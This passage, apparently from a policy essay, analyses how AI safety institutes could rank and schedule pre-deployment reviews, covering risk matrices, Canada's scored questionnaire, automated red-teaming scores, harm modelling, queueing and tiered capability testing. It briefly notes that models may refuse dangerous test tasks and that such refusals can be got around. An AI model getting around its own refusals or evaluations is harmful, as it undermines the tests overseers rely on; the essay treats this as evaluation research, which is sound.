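However, Dawes could compare predictions with grades, and nobody has a comparable record of which AI systems turned out to be dangerous. A correlation also describes the whole list, whereas reviewers care mostly about the top of it. Two scores can be closely correlated over 100 systems and still put different systems in the top three. A score that ranks most systems roughly correctly can therefore still leave out one that goes on to cause a disaster.

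### Errors from coarse categories

The case against simple scores comes from risk analysis. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Tony Cox (2008) examined the mathematics of the risk matrix, a commonly used grid with categories of likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a priority, often shown as green, yellow or red.

Cox found that a typical matrix could correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks often fall into the same cell. A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose "high" likelihood starts at 10% and "high" severity at $50 million. A 9% chance of losing $90 million has an expected loss of $8.1 million, but it counts as low likelihood. An 11% chance of losing $51 million has an expected loss of $5.6 million, yet it counts as high on both scales and gets the higher priority.

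These errors are worst when the frequent problems are mild and the rare ones severe. Cox showed that in such cases a matrix can do worse than choosing at random. AI systems plausibly have this pattern, since chatbots make small factual errors every day, while a model helping someone cause a mass-casualty attack would be rare.

Arithmetic on such categories is also a problem because scores from 0 to 5 are usually ordinal, which means they give the order of the steps but not the distance between them. A capability of 4 is higher than a capability of 2, but nobody has shown that it is twice as high. If the reviewers in the example above labeled the weakest category of safeguards 7 instead of 5, the categories would stay in the same order and contain the same systems, but the open-weight model's weighted score would rise from 3.6 to 4.0 and overtake the coding agent's.

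Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, nevertheless strongly recommend risk matrices to AI developers, because they allow comparisons and help set priorities. They are less enthusiastic about checklists, which they consider useful mainly for letting staff throughout a company make routine decisions. Their recommendation is compatible with Cox's criticism if developers use a matrix only to separate obviously serious risks from obviously minor ones. A matrix is a poor basis for choosing between two systems with similar scores. Reviewers can reduce this problem by defining each category with a numerical range, such as the number of users, and by keeping the original figures alongside the scores.

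### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) is a scored questionnaire that federal departments must complete when they want software to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people, such as whether to grant a visa. The AIA therefore assesses a system in a particular use, not a general model.

The form has grown over time. In May 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat was still using 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation, meaning measures to reduce the risk. The government amended the underlying directive on 24 June 2025 and added more detailed questions, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The current version, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page of 28 May 2026 describes, has 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions. The risk questions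 cover six areas:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of all risk points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13.0% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10.1% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8.9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4.7% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30.8% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 32.5% |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 100% |

The last column shows each area's weight in practice. Questions about data can add slightly more points than questions about the effects on people's rights, health and income. A project with every possible point for impact and none in the other areas would score 31%, which is Level II, "moderate impact". A real project is unlikely to have such answers, but this shows how far low scores elsewhere can offset the highest possible impact score.

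The percentage determines which of four levels applies. Level I is up to 25%, Level II is 26% to 50%, Level III is 51% to 75%, and Level IV is above 75%.

Departments take 15% off their risk score if they earn at least 80% of the 77 available mitigation points. A project with 140 risk points, or 83% of the maximum, gets no reduction with 61 mitigation points and stays in Level IV. With 62, its score falls to 119, or 70%, and it moves to Level III, which halves the minimum number of outside experts.

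A Level I project needs no peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Levels II and III require at least one expert, and Level IV requires at least two experts and two independent reports. Projects with 44 and 126 risk points therefore have the same minimum requirement, an example of Cox's complaint that one category can contain different risks.

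The guide suggests allowing one to three months for a review. Reviewers first check the department's answers and confirm the level. If they find discrepancies, they wait for the department to deal with them before looking at matters such as data quality, fairness, privacy and security. They don't have to reproduce the system's outputs, so a Canadian peer review can be much closer to a document audit than to the expert attacks in an AISI evaluation.

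The level also affects how much people must be involved in decisions. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a Level I or II system could decide without direct human involvement, but a person had to make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

Two Government of Canada forms completed before the 2025 update show how the scoring works. On one, the mitigation credit reduced a raw score of 54 to 46, which put the project in Level II. The other, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that helps manage employment insurance work, had a raw score of 30 and no reduction. That put it in Level I, so it needed no peer review.

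Because of that exemption, outside experts check the answers only at Level II and above, so a department that underestimates its risks badly enough to land in Level I avoids the check. The instructions make this more likely because they tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A team can therefore get a low risk score just because it knows little about its system.

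Departments must complete the form again before the system goes into use and publish the result, so they should fill some gaps. But when choosing which systems to review, it would be safer to give unknown answers the highest score, or at least count them separately.

The AIA also avoids the problem of scarce reviewers, because every project at Level II or above gets a review and the department has to find the experts. An institute with a fixed staff can't promise a review to every system above a fixed cutoff, so it would have to move the cutoff depending on how many systems were waiting.

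### Whether different people give the same score

A ranking is useful only if two careful people would give the same system similar scores. No published study appears to have compared how separate teams complete Canada's questionnaire for the same project. This is surprising for a compulsory form, and such a study would be inexpensive.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the answers depend on who gives them. Canadian officials quoted in the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* think assessments are better when people from several specialties complete them together. Departments had often left earlier assessments to their IT staff. The World Privacy Forum also warns that the scores can be wrong or misleading.

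Most of the questions have fixed answers, which should help with consistency. But *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of the system that sorts Canadian visa applications, points out that only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long explanation. As a result, the published form contains little about how the system works in practice or whom it affects, and outsiders have little to check a score against.

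A proper test would have to allow for agreement by chance. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two reviewers each pick 30 of 100 systems for intensive review, and their decisions match on 80 of the 100. That sounds impressive, but two people picking 30 at random would match on about 58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52, so the reviewers achieved only about half of the possible improvement over chance.

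*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated testing system from Microsoft Research in which one language model writes test prompts, a second responds and a third judges the response. An independent check of the judgements found high agreement on whether a response was a failure, but the risk scores were less stable. Human reviewers may differ from language models, but they too could plausibly find it easier to agree on whether something went wrong than on how bad it was.

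CART's score is a weighted sum of the kind described above:

risk = 0.35 × severity + 0.25 × blast radius + 0.20 × reproducibility + 0.20 × (5 × confidence)

Blast radius means how far the damage could spread. The judge rates the first three factors from 1 to 5 and its confidence from 0 to 1. A response that isn't a failure scores zero. A failure that scores 4.2 or more gets top priority, with further cutoffs at 3.2 and 2.0. Zhang and colleagues present these weights as one possible policy and suggest that a company with a consumer product might give more weight to severity.

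Adding confidence to severity can rank an uncertain sign of extreme harm below a milder failure that is more certain. A failure with severity 5 (the maximum), blast radius 2, reproducibility 2 and confidence 0.5 scores 3.15 and falls into the third priority group. One with severity 3, blast radius 4, reproducibility 4 and confidence 0.9 scores 3.75 and falls into the second. That order may be sensible for deciding which bug to fix first, but when deciding what to investigate, the uncertain sign of extreme harm is often the better use of an expert's time.

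CART ranks test findings rather than deployments, and a finding gets a score only after somebody has chosen the model and spent part of a testing budget on it. Averaging these scores wouldn't give a fair score for the model, because CART is designed to return to areas where it has found weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results don't show how often failures occur in real use.

### Estimating the harm instead of scoring it

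Reviewers can avoid arbitrary points by estimating harm in units such as dollars or deaths. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a method for this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and have applied it mainly to cyberattacks. They describe a scenario in detail, then estimate how often someone attempts it, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success would do. Multiplying the three estimates gives the expected harm.

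For misuse, they split the frequency into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes in a year, and the chance of success into the steps an attacker has to complete. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 criminal groups each attempt five ransomware attacks a year. Each attempt has a 50% chance of getting into a network, then a 40% chance of avoiding detection, then a 10% chance of locking the important files. The overall chance of success is 2%, so 1,000 attempts lead to 20 successful attacks. If each one does $2 million in damage, the annual total is $40 million.

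Now suppose a new model lets each group make ten attempts a year and raises the chance of the last step to 20%. Successful attacks rise to 80 and the damage to $160 million, of which $120 million is due to the model. A reviewer using a scale from 0 to 5 might record this change as one more point for capability.

The numbers are hard to find. Murray and colleagues start with historical data to estimate the risk without AI. To estimate a model's effect, they choose benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty and ask experts what would change if a model could solve each one. The experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They first work alone, then discuss their answers and revise them. A computer simulation repeats the calculation many times with values from the experts' ranges, which gives a spread of possible losses.

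That spread can be very wide. If four estimates could each be wrong by a factor of three, their product could be wrong by a factor of 81 when all the errors point the same way. Even if the errors are independent, the product could realistically be wrong by a factor of nine. A simulation shows this uncertainty but can't reduce it.

Murray and colleagues tested whether an expert would notice bad estimates. They altered three of the 12 probabilities in a scenario, along with the reasons given for them, and sent the scenario to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the other nine estimates were right or that a second expert would have agreed with them.

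The method also takes a lot of work. The types of attacker, target and attack that the researchers list combine into 560 possible scenarios, so they have to select a few. Once the experts have linked benchmark results to risk, reviewers can reuse the work for later models, but only while the benchmark remains difficult.

Despite these problems, numerical estimates have an important advantage over scores because researchers can learn from their errors. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in cyber losses and losses barely change, researchers can look for the mistaken assumption. A risk score of 3.8 makes no such prediction. Numerical estimates also let regulators set limits in real units. For instance, American aviation rules require that failures preventing a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

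For accidental hazards, the calculation can be much shorter. Suppose the hospital assistant from the earlier example recommends 500 doses a day, one in 1,000 of them is dangerous, and staff catch nine in ten of those. About 18 dangerous doses a year would reach patients. The hospital could check both error rates in a trial before release, and even a rough estimate would give reviewers a reason to look again at a system that ranked last under all three formulas.

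## Dividing review time among the systems on the list

Reviewers can use risk scores to identify the systems likely to do the most harm, but those systems aren't always the best ones to review. A review prevents harm only if the reviewers find the flaw and somebody then changes the release. Six weeks of expert work on a very dangerous system may achieve nothing if current tests can't detect the danger or if the developer ignores the report.

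### The value of a week of review

The harm that a review averts, per week of work, is

V = P(flaw) × H × P(found) × P(acted on) ÷ T

P(flaw) is the probability that, without the review, the system would be released with a serious flaw. Flaws that the developer's own staff would have caught before release don't count. H is the harm the flaw would cause, measured in dollars, deaths or any other unit that allows comparison between systems. Multiplying P(flaw) by H gives the expected harm.

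P(found) is the probability that a review of the planned length would detect the flaw if it exists. It depends heavily on how often the flaw appears. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far one test result can change a reasonable person's belief under a fixed testing budget. Suppose a model fails either in one session in 100 or never. If it does fail that often, 300 independent tests have only a 5% chance of missing the failure, so a clean result is strong evidence of safety. If it fails in one session in 10,000, the same 300 tests will miss the failure 97% of the time, and reviewers would need about 30,000 tests for equally strong evidence. Kaur concludes that below some failure rate, no fixed set of questions of practical size can provide that evidence.

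Skilled attackers can do better than a fixed set of questions because they look for the conditions that trigger a flaw. But a method that makes safe and dangerous models fail equally often is useless for telling them apart, no matter how many failures it produces.

P(acted on) is the probability that somebody responds to the finding in a way that prevents the harm. It depends on the reviewer as well as the developer. According to Transformer, AISI seems to have more influence across its own government than CAISI does, and it works with other agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, which removed the public pressure that a published finding can put on a developer. The same finding could therefore be more likely to be acted on coming from AISI than from CAISI.

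T is the number of weeks the review would occupy the expert team.

Suppose System X is a powerful agent that misbehaves only in rare circumstances, and its developer is in a hurry to launch. System Y is a customer-service assistant that may leak account details. Good tests for such leaks exist, and Y's developer would readily fix any leak the tests found.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| P(flaw) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
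| Harm | 100 | 60 |
| Expected harm | 30 | 6 |
| P(found) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| P(acted on) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Harm averted by a review | 3.0 | 4.32 |
| Weeks | 6 | 2 |
| Harm averted per week | 0.5 | 2.16 |

X has five times Y's expected harm, but reviewing Y averts more harm than reviewing X and takes a third of the time. If the team spends its six weeks reviewing three systems like Y, it averts 12.96 units of harm, more than four times as much as reviewing X would.

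Ranking by value per week works well when reviewers have many short reviews to choose from, but it can fail when they have to fit a few long ones into a fixed period. Suppose the team has six weeks, and the only candidates are one system like Y and a System Z whose six-week review would avert 9.0. Y has the higher value per week, but reviewing it would leave only four weeks, which is too short for Z, so the team should review Z instead. With a short list, reviewers can compare the combinations of reviews that fit the available time.

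### Evidence from workplace inspections

Nobody seems to have measured how much harm AI reviews prevent, but economists have done this for workplace inspections. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which can visit fewer than 1% of the workplaces it oversees. From 1999 to 2014, its largest inspection programme listed workplaces with high past injury rates and chose among them at random. The economists compared the chosen workplaces with the others and found that an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the study's estimate that this was worth about $125,000, or 35 times the cost of the inspection.

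The researchers then estimated that, with the same number of inspections, OSHA could have averted 2.2 times as many injuries as the actual programme did by choosing the workplaces where inspections were likely to prevent the most injuries. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, the researchers describe these as workplaces that would take the steps needed to reduce injuries after a visit, which is close to what P(acted on) measures for AI.

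But choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have averted 2.1 times as many, which is almost as good. Even simply ranking workplaces by their injuries over several past years would have averted 1.9 times as many. Most of the gain therefore came from measuring risk better, and estimating the effect of each inspection added little.

This result is a reason not to expect too much from the formula. It would rank systems in the same order as expected harm if reviewers were equally likely to find and fix a flaw in every system and every review took the same time. Its extra terms matter only when systems differ a lot in these respects. AI systems probably differ more than workplaces do, since an OSHA inspector can see a missing guard rail in almost any factory, while some AI flaws appear only in long runs or after a particular prompt. In the example, the chance that reviewers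 find a flaw and somebody acts on it is 10% for X and 72% for Y.

### When the estimates are guesses

One objection to the formula is that reviewers would be guessing most of the numbers. P(found) is especially hard to estimate, because reviewers rarely learn about the flaws they missed.

But reviewers can choose between two systems without exact numbers if they know whether a plausible error would change the choice. Even if X certainly had a flaw, reviewing it would avert only 10.0, less than the 12.96 from reviewing three systems like Y. If instead the developer were certain to act, reviewing X would avert 6.0. P(found) alone would have to rise from 0.2 to above 0.86 to change the order. However, two smaller errors could together change it. With P(found) at 0.5 and P(acted on) at 0.9, reviewing X would avert 13.5.

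This kind of check shows reviewers which guess to improve. Murray and colleagues recommend using risk models to find the largest sources of uncertainty, then focusing further evaluations on them. For X, an afternoon with the people who would run the tests is probably more useful than another meeting about how likely the flaw is.

Reviewers may also favour flaws that are easy to find. Conversable Economist describes this problem at the US tax authority, which audits many low-income people because errors in their claims are easy to prove, although auditing the very rich could bring in more money. The formula partly protects against this because it multiplies the chance of a finding by the harm, but managers remove that protection if they judge reviewers by how many flaws they report.

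### Very large harms and reserved places

Extreme harms cause a different problem, because a model's rank can depend on the estimate of a very small probability. Suppose a model might have a flaw that would let it help someone start a pandemic, and reviewers put the harm at 10 million units. They estimate a one in 10,000 chance that the flaw exists, a 5% chance that the review would find it if it does, and a 50% chance that the developer would then act. A six-week review would avert an expected 25 units, or about 4.2 a week, which puts the model well ahead of Y. If the chance of the flaw is one in 100,000, the value falls to about 0.4 a week, and the model ranks below even X.

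Nobody can reliably tell one chance in 10,000 from one in 100,000 for an event that has never happened. Yet that difference determines where the team spends six weeks, and a few systems with such tiny probabilities could fill the whole year. An official can just as easily make the opposite error, rounding a tiny probability down to zero and never reviewing the system.

It is sensible to reserve some review time for the most severe risks. An institute with 48 weeks of team time might set aside 12 for systems that could plausibly contribute to mass deaths, and allocate the other 36 by value per week. Reviews of severe risks would then take no more than a quarter of the year if the institute overestimated those risks, and would still happen if it underestimated them. Within the reserved weeks, reviewers can choose the systems where they have the best chance of finding a problem and getting it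 fixed.

The institute should state openly that reserving places may reduce the total harm it averts. If it uses a reserved place to review one system like X instead of three like Y, it averts 9.96 fewer units of harm by its own estimates. It may still want to do this if it distrusts the estimates or considers a catastrophe worse than the same total harm spread over many small accidents. The number of places to reserve therefore depends partly on the institute's values. The institute also needs an entry rule, such as requiring a written account of how the system could lead to the disaster, so that an official's worry alone isn't enough to claim a place.

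### Systems that are too hard to test

A system can have a low value per week of review and still be dangerous. Reviewing X would only reduce its expected harm from 30 units to 27. If reviewers can't test a dangerous system properly, it may be better to delay its release or limit who can use it.

Delay can also take less of the reviewers' time. If the developer halved the expected harm by restricting X to a small group of users, that would avert 15 units, five times as much as the review. If the developer waited until researchers had a test with an 80% chance of finding the flaw, a later review would avert 12 units instead of 3. But users lose the system's benefits while they wait, and neither AISI nor CAISI can order a delay.

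Reviewers should therefore decide where to spend their time separately from whether a system is ready for release. Otherwise, developers would benefit from giving reviewers poor access, which would lower P(found), move their systems down the list and let them launch without a review. Reviewers can avoid rewarding this by estimating P(found) as if the developer had given full access, and by publicly recommending a limited release if the developer refuses to give it.

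### A simulation of four ways to order a queue

An institute could adopt a rule for what to handle first instead of estimating the value of every review. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) compares four such rules in a computer simulation. The simulated supervisor receives reports about AI risks and incidents rather than reviewing systems before deployment, so the results apply here only by analogy.

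The researchers expect more such reports than the available people can handle. A monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) recorded about 20 AI incidents and hazards a month in 2018 and more than 500 a month by late 2023.

In the simulation, ordinary users send an average of 25 reports a month, organised public testing efforts send 12 and experts send five. Each report is assigned the amount of work needed to process it, the potential damage, and an "accessibility" between 0 and 1, which measures how easily someone could encounter or exploit the problem. The researchers drew these values at random from distributions that roughly resembled earlier studies of reporting. Expert reports tend to be more serious and take more work to process, but they describe problems that fewer people would encounter. Under these settings, experts send about 12% of the reports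 but create about 35% of the work.

Each report also gets a priority score:

p = ln(1 + a × d)

where a is accessibility, d is potential damage and ln is the natural logarithm.

One policy takes reports in order of arrival and another takes them at random. The priority policy picks the reports with the highest total score that the supervisor has the capacity to process. The diversity policy does the same but adjusts the scores to favour a mixture of risk types. The researchers ran each policy 100 times over 15 simulated months. They used the first three months to measure the workload, of which the supervisor could handle only half.

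| Policy | Mean cost of a processed report | Mean potential damage | Damage per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 8.60 | 181 | 21 |
| Random | 8.17 | 205 | 25 |
| Priority | 11.18 | 559 | 50 |
| Diversity | 9.67 | 458 | 47 |

The average report handled under the priority policy had about three times the potential damage of one handled in order of arrival, but it also took more resources, so the supervisor could process fewer reports. The last column gives a fairer comparison by dividing the damage by the resources used. By this measure, the priority policy was about 2.4 times as good as taking reports in order of arrival. The diversity policy did only about 5% worse than the priority policy and covered more kinds of risk.

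Every policy neglected something. Processing reports in order of arrival left a growing backlog. It also gave little attention to long-term problems such as AI alignment, because most reports came from users and concerned matters like privacy and misinformation. Random selection also picked mostly users' reports, regardless of severity. The priority policy favoured reports from experts and public testing over users' complaints. The diversity policy reduced this imbalance but could still pass over users who had noticed a new kind of behaviour before any expert had.

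The priority score can also lead a supervisor to pass over a catastrophe to deal with several minor problems. Suppose two problems each have an accessibility of 0.5, but one has a potential damage of 100 and the other 10,000. Their scores are 3.9 and 8.5. If three reports of the smaller problem take as long to process as one of the larger, the priority policy chooses the three, although their combined potential damage is only 300. This happens because the score uses a logarithm, which Cebrian and colleagues chose to stop extreme cases from dominating. Reserved places are a better solution because they limit the time spent on extreme cases without shrinking the estimated harm.

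The researchers then added feedback. In this version, people send more reports if the supervisor handles a large share of their earlier ones and fewer if it doesn't. Risks become rarer when the supervisor deals with them and return when it stops. Over time, experts reported more while users and public testers reported less. Security and alignment problems declined, but poor user experience and content moderation failures came back.

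This warning is plausible, but much of it follows from the model's assumptions. In the model, only ordinary users report problems with user experience or content moderation, so when they lose interest, the supervisor inevitably stops learning about these problems. It would take a survey or a field study to find out whether real users would give up in this way.

Cebrian and colleagues also tried their method on WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to April 2024. They used 152,296 conversations flagged as toxic in place of risk reports, and compared only the priority and first-come policies. They estimated cost and damage with an automated toxicity detector, and accessibility from the number of turns in a conversation, up to ten. The priority policy handled the more damaging cases earlier, as expected, since it sorted them partly by damage.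 The test shows that the method can run on real data, but not that either policy would prevent more harm. Toxicity is also a poor measure of danger, because a polite conversation about growing a pathogen could score close to zero.

For pre-deployment reviews, the simulation's biggest omission is the possibility that the supervisor fails. Somebody has already noticed each problem, and processing the report always makes similar incidents less likely, so P(found) and P(acted on) in the formula are both 1. The simulation therefore supports starting with serious cases that don't take too long and keeping some variety, but reviewers can't use it to decide what to do about a system like X.

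### Queues and release dates

Unlike the supervisor in the simulation, who can return to an old report a month later, a pre-deployment reviewer often can't return to a system because it will already be on sale. An institute with too few reviewers may therefore have no visible backlog, because the systems it didn't reach have left the queue.

Release dates can change the best order of reviews. Suppose Y launches in two weeks and X in eight. If the team reviews Y first, it can finish both reviews before launch and avert 7.32 units of harm. If it starts with X because X is riskier, Y will launch unreviewed and the team will avert only 3.0 units. If X instead launches in six weeks and Y in eight, the team should start with X, although Y has the higher value per week, because only that order lets it finish both in time.

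A fixed review period also makes long reviews less valuable. If X needs a six-week review but the American framework allows only 30 days, the team must cut the review short, which lowers P(found). The developer also has less time to respond, which lowers P(acted on). Suppose Y's developer has a 90% chance of fixing a flaw that reviewers report a month before launch, but only a 30% chance of fixing one they report in the final week. Reporting the flaw late then cuts the value of Y's review from 4.32 to 1.44.

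Research on drug approvals suggests that deadlines also affect reviewers' decisions. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that decisions at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) piled up just before its deadlines. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives corrected figures from an earlier analysis by Carpenter. Of the 88 drugs approved close to a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later received the most serious safety warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs.

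These percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few corrections could change them a lot. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute the link between deadlines and safety, citing errors in the data and other differences between the drugs. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review and prove more dangerous, whatever the deadline.

That explanation is less convincing for calendar dates. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays. Drugs approved just before these dates had more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, especially those that regulators had rushed most. This is still a correlation, but it is a good reason for AI reviewers to record how much of the planned testing they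 completed, and not to count a review cut short by a launch as a clean result.

Random bunching adds to the delays. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* counts five companies that let CAISI test models before release, and they have little reason to space out their launches for its convenience. Suppose systems arrive at random, one team takes them in order, and each review lasts exactly T weeks. A standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts:

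W = ρT / (2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of time that the team is busy. With two-week reviews, the average wait is one week if the team is busy half the time, four weeks at 80% and nine weeks at 90%. At 90%, the team has enough time to review every system eventually, but the average system would wait more than twice as long as the 30-day access period.

An institute that wants to meet short deadlines therefore needs some spare capacity, which a finance ministry may see as waste. Reviewers can use the quiet weeks to build better tests for systems like X and pause that work when a developer delivers a model a month before launch.

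## Starting with cheap tests and escalating

Reviewers can shorten the queue by testing in stages. Every system gets a screening test, and only systems with worrying results go on to slower, more expensive testing. Unlike risk scores, which mostly use facts that the developer supplies, a screening test runs the system itself. However, a harmful system that passes the screening test may never get a closer look.

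### AISI's three tiers

In October 2024 AISI described a pilot scheme of this kind, with three tiers of testing:

| Tier | Methods | Time | When AISI would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report | To spot possible concerns quickly |
| 2, standard | Tailored attempts to draw out the model's abilities, new attack strategies, some expert red teaming | One to two weeks | If Tier 1 suggests more capability in an area of concern than the best earlier models had |
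| 3, elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes an uplift study | Several weeks | After a large jump in capability or concerning results in Tier 2 |

AISI designs its tests and drafts the form of its report before it receives a model, so it can start immediately. A model that went through all three tiers one after another would still need at least about five weeks, longer than the 30 days in the American framework.

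The condition for reaching Tier 2 compares a model with the best earlier ones, which is a weakness if reviewers take it literally. An open-weight model that only equals last year's best closed model shows no increase in capability, yet anyone can remove its safeguards. More generally, AISI said it didn't know how well results in one tier predict results in the next, or when a cheap test would clear a model that a deeper one would have flagged.

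AISI called the tiers a work in progress and its "ideal end state", and it doesn't seem to have published a newer version. It still appears to favour starting small. Its blog lists a July 2026 "preliminary assessment", done with CAISI, of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) includes similar advice from INESIA, the French evaluation institute. INESIA advises evaluators with limited resources to work out which results would change the next decision, then run light tests and test in more depth only if the results give them a reason to.

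AISI can also report quickly. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model in April, though it may have started testing earlier. The clearest change since 2024 is in how AISI tests models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that the institute now runs frontier models with several limits on computation, because low limits had hidden much of what the models could do.

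### How much testing a regulator can demand

In the EU, how much testing to require is partly a legal question. The AI Act's duty to evaluate models for systemic risk has applied since August 2025, and EU law requires regulators to keep their demands proportionate. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) work out what proportionality means for AI tests in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, published in *Science*. Several of them work at the European AI Office, but the article gives their personal views.

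A proportionate evaluation has to be suitable, necessary and balanced. It is suitable if it provides at least a minimum amount of information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest judging suitability by whether the evaluation resembles real conditions, detects meaningful changes in performance, measures something relevant to the risk and follows sound measurement practice. A test that every model passes, or that no model can begin to solve, is not sensitive enough to detect those changes.

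An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation provides at least as much information with less burden. Burden includes staff time, computing and the cost of developing the test, as well as intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of the model. Suppose Test A takes one week and provides 3 units of information, Test B takes four weeks and provides 6, and Test C takes five weeks and provides 5. A regulator shouldn't require C, because B provides more information in less time. A and B are on what economists call the Pareto frontier, meaning that getting more information than either one provides requires accepting more burden.

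In balancing, the regulator chooses between A and B by asking whether the extra information justifies the extra burden, given how dangerous the model seems and how large the developer is. Mougan and colleagues would also consider whether the developer caused its own difficulty. For example, a company that chose a launch date two weeks away has a weak case against a three-week test.

They illustrate the method with an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three benchmarks:

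- HonestCyberEval shows the model the pieces of code that contain planted flaws. It is simple to set up and cheap to run.
- BountyBench comes closer to the conditions in which security experts work and covers more kinds of task, but evaluators have to connect and run several systems.
- CyberGym has a larger and more varied set of flaws and tests the whole process of finding and exploiting them. It appears to be the most expensive.

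HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym can each be the cheapest way to get a certain level of information, so a regulator may need all three. It might require HonestCyberEval first and ask for BountyBench or CyberGym only if there are signs of higher risk.

The comparison is qualitative, and Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure how much information an evaluation provides. Real tests don't come with scores like the 3, 5 and 6 above, and one test may be more realistic while another gives more reliable results. A developer and a regulator could therefore accept the framework and still disagree about which test is necessary. The regulator could draw some support from the precautionary principle, which is also part of EU law. Mougan and colleagues think it gives considerable weight to continuing tests until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate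 of the risk.

### What an easy test can rule out

A model passes a test of dangerous capability by doing something dangerous. Failing an easy test is strong evidence that the model lacks the capability, but passing is only weak evidence that the model is dangerous in practice. For example, if a model can't exploit a flaw when HonestCyberEval points to the code that contains it, the model is unlikely to find and exploit a similar flaw hidden in a million lines. If it succeeds, it may still be unable to find the flaw without help.

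Suppose that 10 of 100 models could carry out a real attack. Each of these dangerous models has a 98% chance of passing the easy test, and each of the 90 harmless models has a 50% chance. On average, about 45 models fail and only 0.2 of those are dangerous, so a failure reduces the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 0.4%. About 55 models pass and 9.8 of those are dangerous, so a pass raises the chance only to 18%, which is enough to justify a closer look but not to block a release.

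With hard tests, by contrast, a pass is more informative than a failure. A model that breaks into a realistic company network has clearly shown a dangerous ability, but a model that fails may have been one step away from succeeding. This is a good reason to start with the easy test, which is mainly useful for ruling models out.

A model's failure at a dangerous task is reassuring only if the model really tried and had working tools. AISI's *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a check of 6,390 test records that found refusals and faults in tool use. A model that refuses to attack a computer may be able to do so once somebody gets around the refusal. Before clearing a model, reviewers should therefore read some of its failed attempts, which takes much less time than an intensive review.

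### What screening saves and what it misses

Suppose reviewers have 100 systems, 5 of them hazardous. A screening test takes half a week per system, catches 80% of the hazardous ones and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. An intensive review takes six weeks per system and finds the problem in 90% of the hazardous systems it examines.

Screening every system takes 50 weeks. It flags 4 hazardous systems and 19 harmless ones, and intensive review of these 23 takes another 138 weeks. The reviewers find 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 hazards, and the whole process, including screening, takes 188 weeks.

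| | Weeks | Hazards found | Weeks per hazard found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen all 100, then review those flagged | 188 | 3.6 | 52 |
| Review all 100 | 600 | 4.5 | 133 |
| Review about 31 chosen at random | 188 | 1.4 | 133 |

For the same 188 weeks, screening finds more than two and a half times as many hazards as choosing systems at random. It takes 412 fewer weeks than reviewing every system, but misses 1.4 hazards instead of 0.5. An institute with 600 weeks available might reasonably review them all if each hazard could kill many people.

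More generally, screening finds more hazards per week than reviewing everything if

s/d + q < a

where s is the length of the screening test, d is the length of the intensive review, q is the share of all systems that the screen flags and a is the share of hazardous systems that it catches. In the example, the left side is 0.08 + 0.23 = 0.31, comfortably below 0.8. But if models improve until the same test flags more than about 72% of them, reviewers would do better to skip it. An easy screening test therefore needs regular replacement, just as a hard one does.

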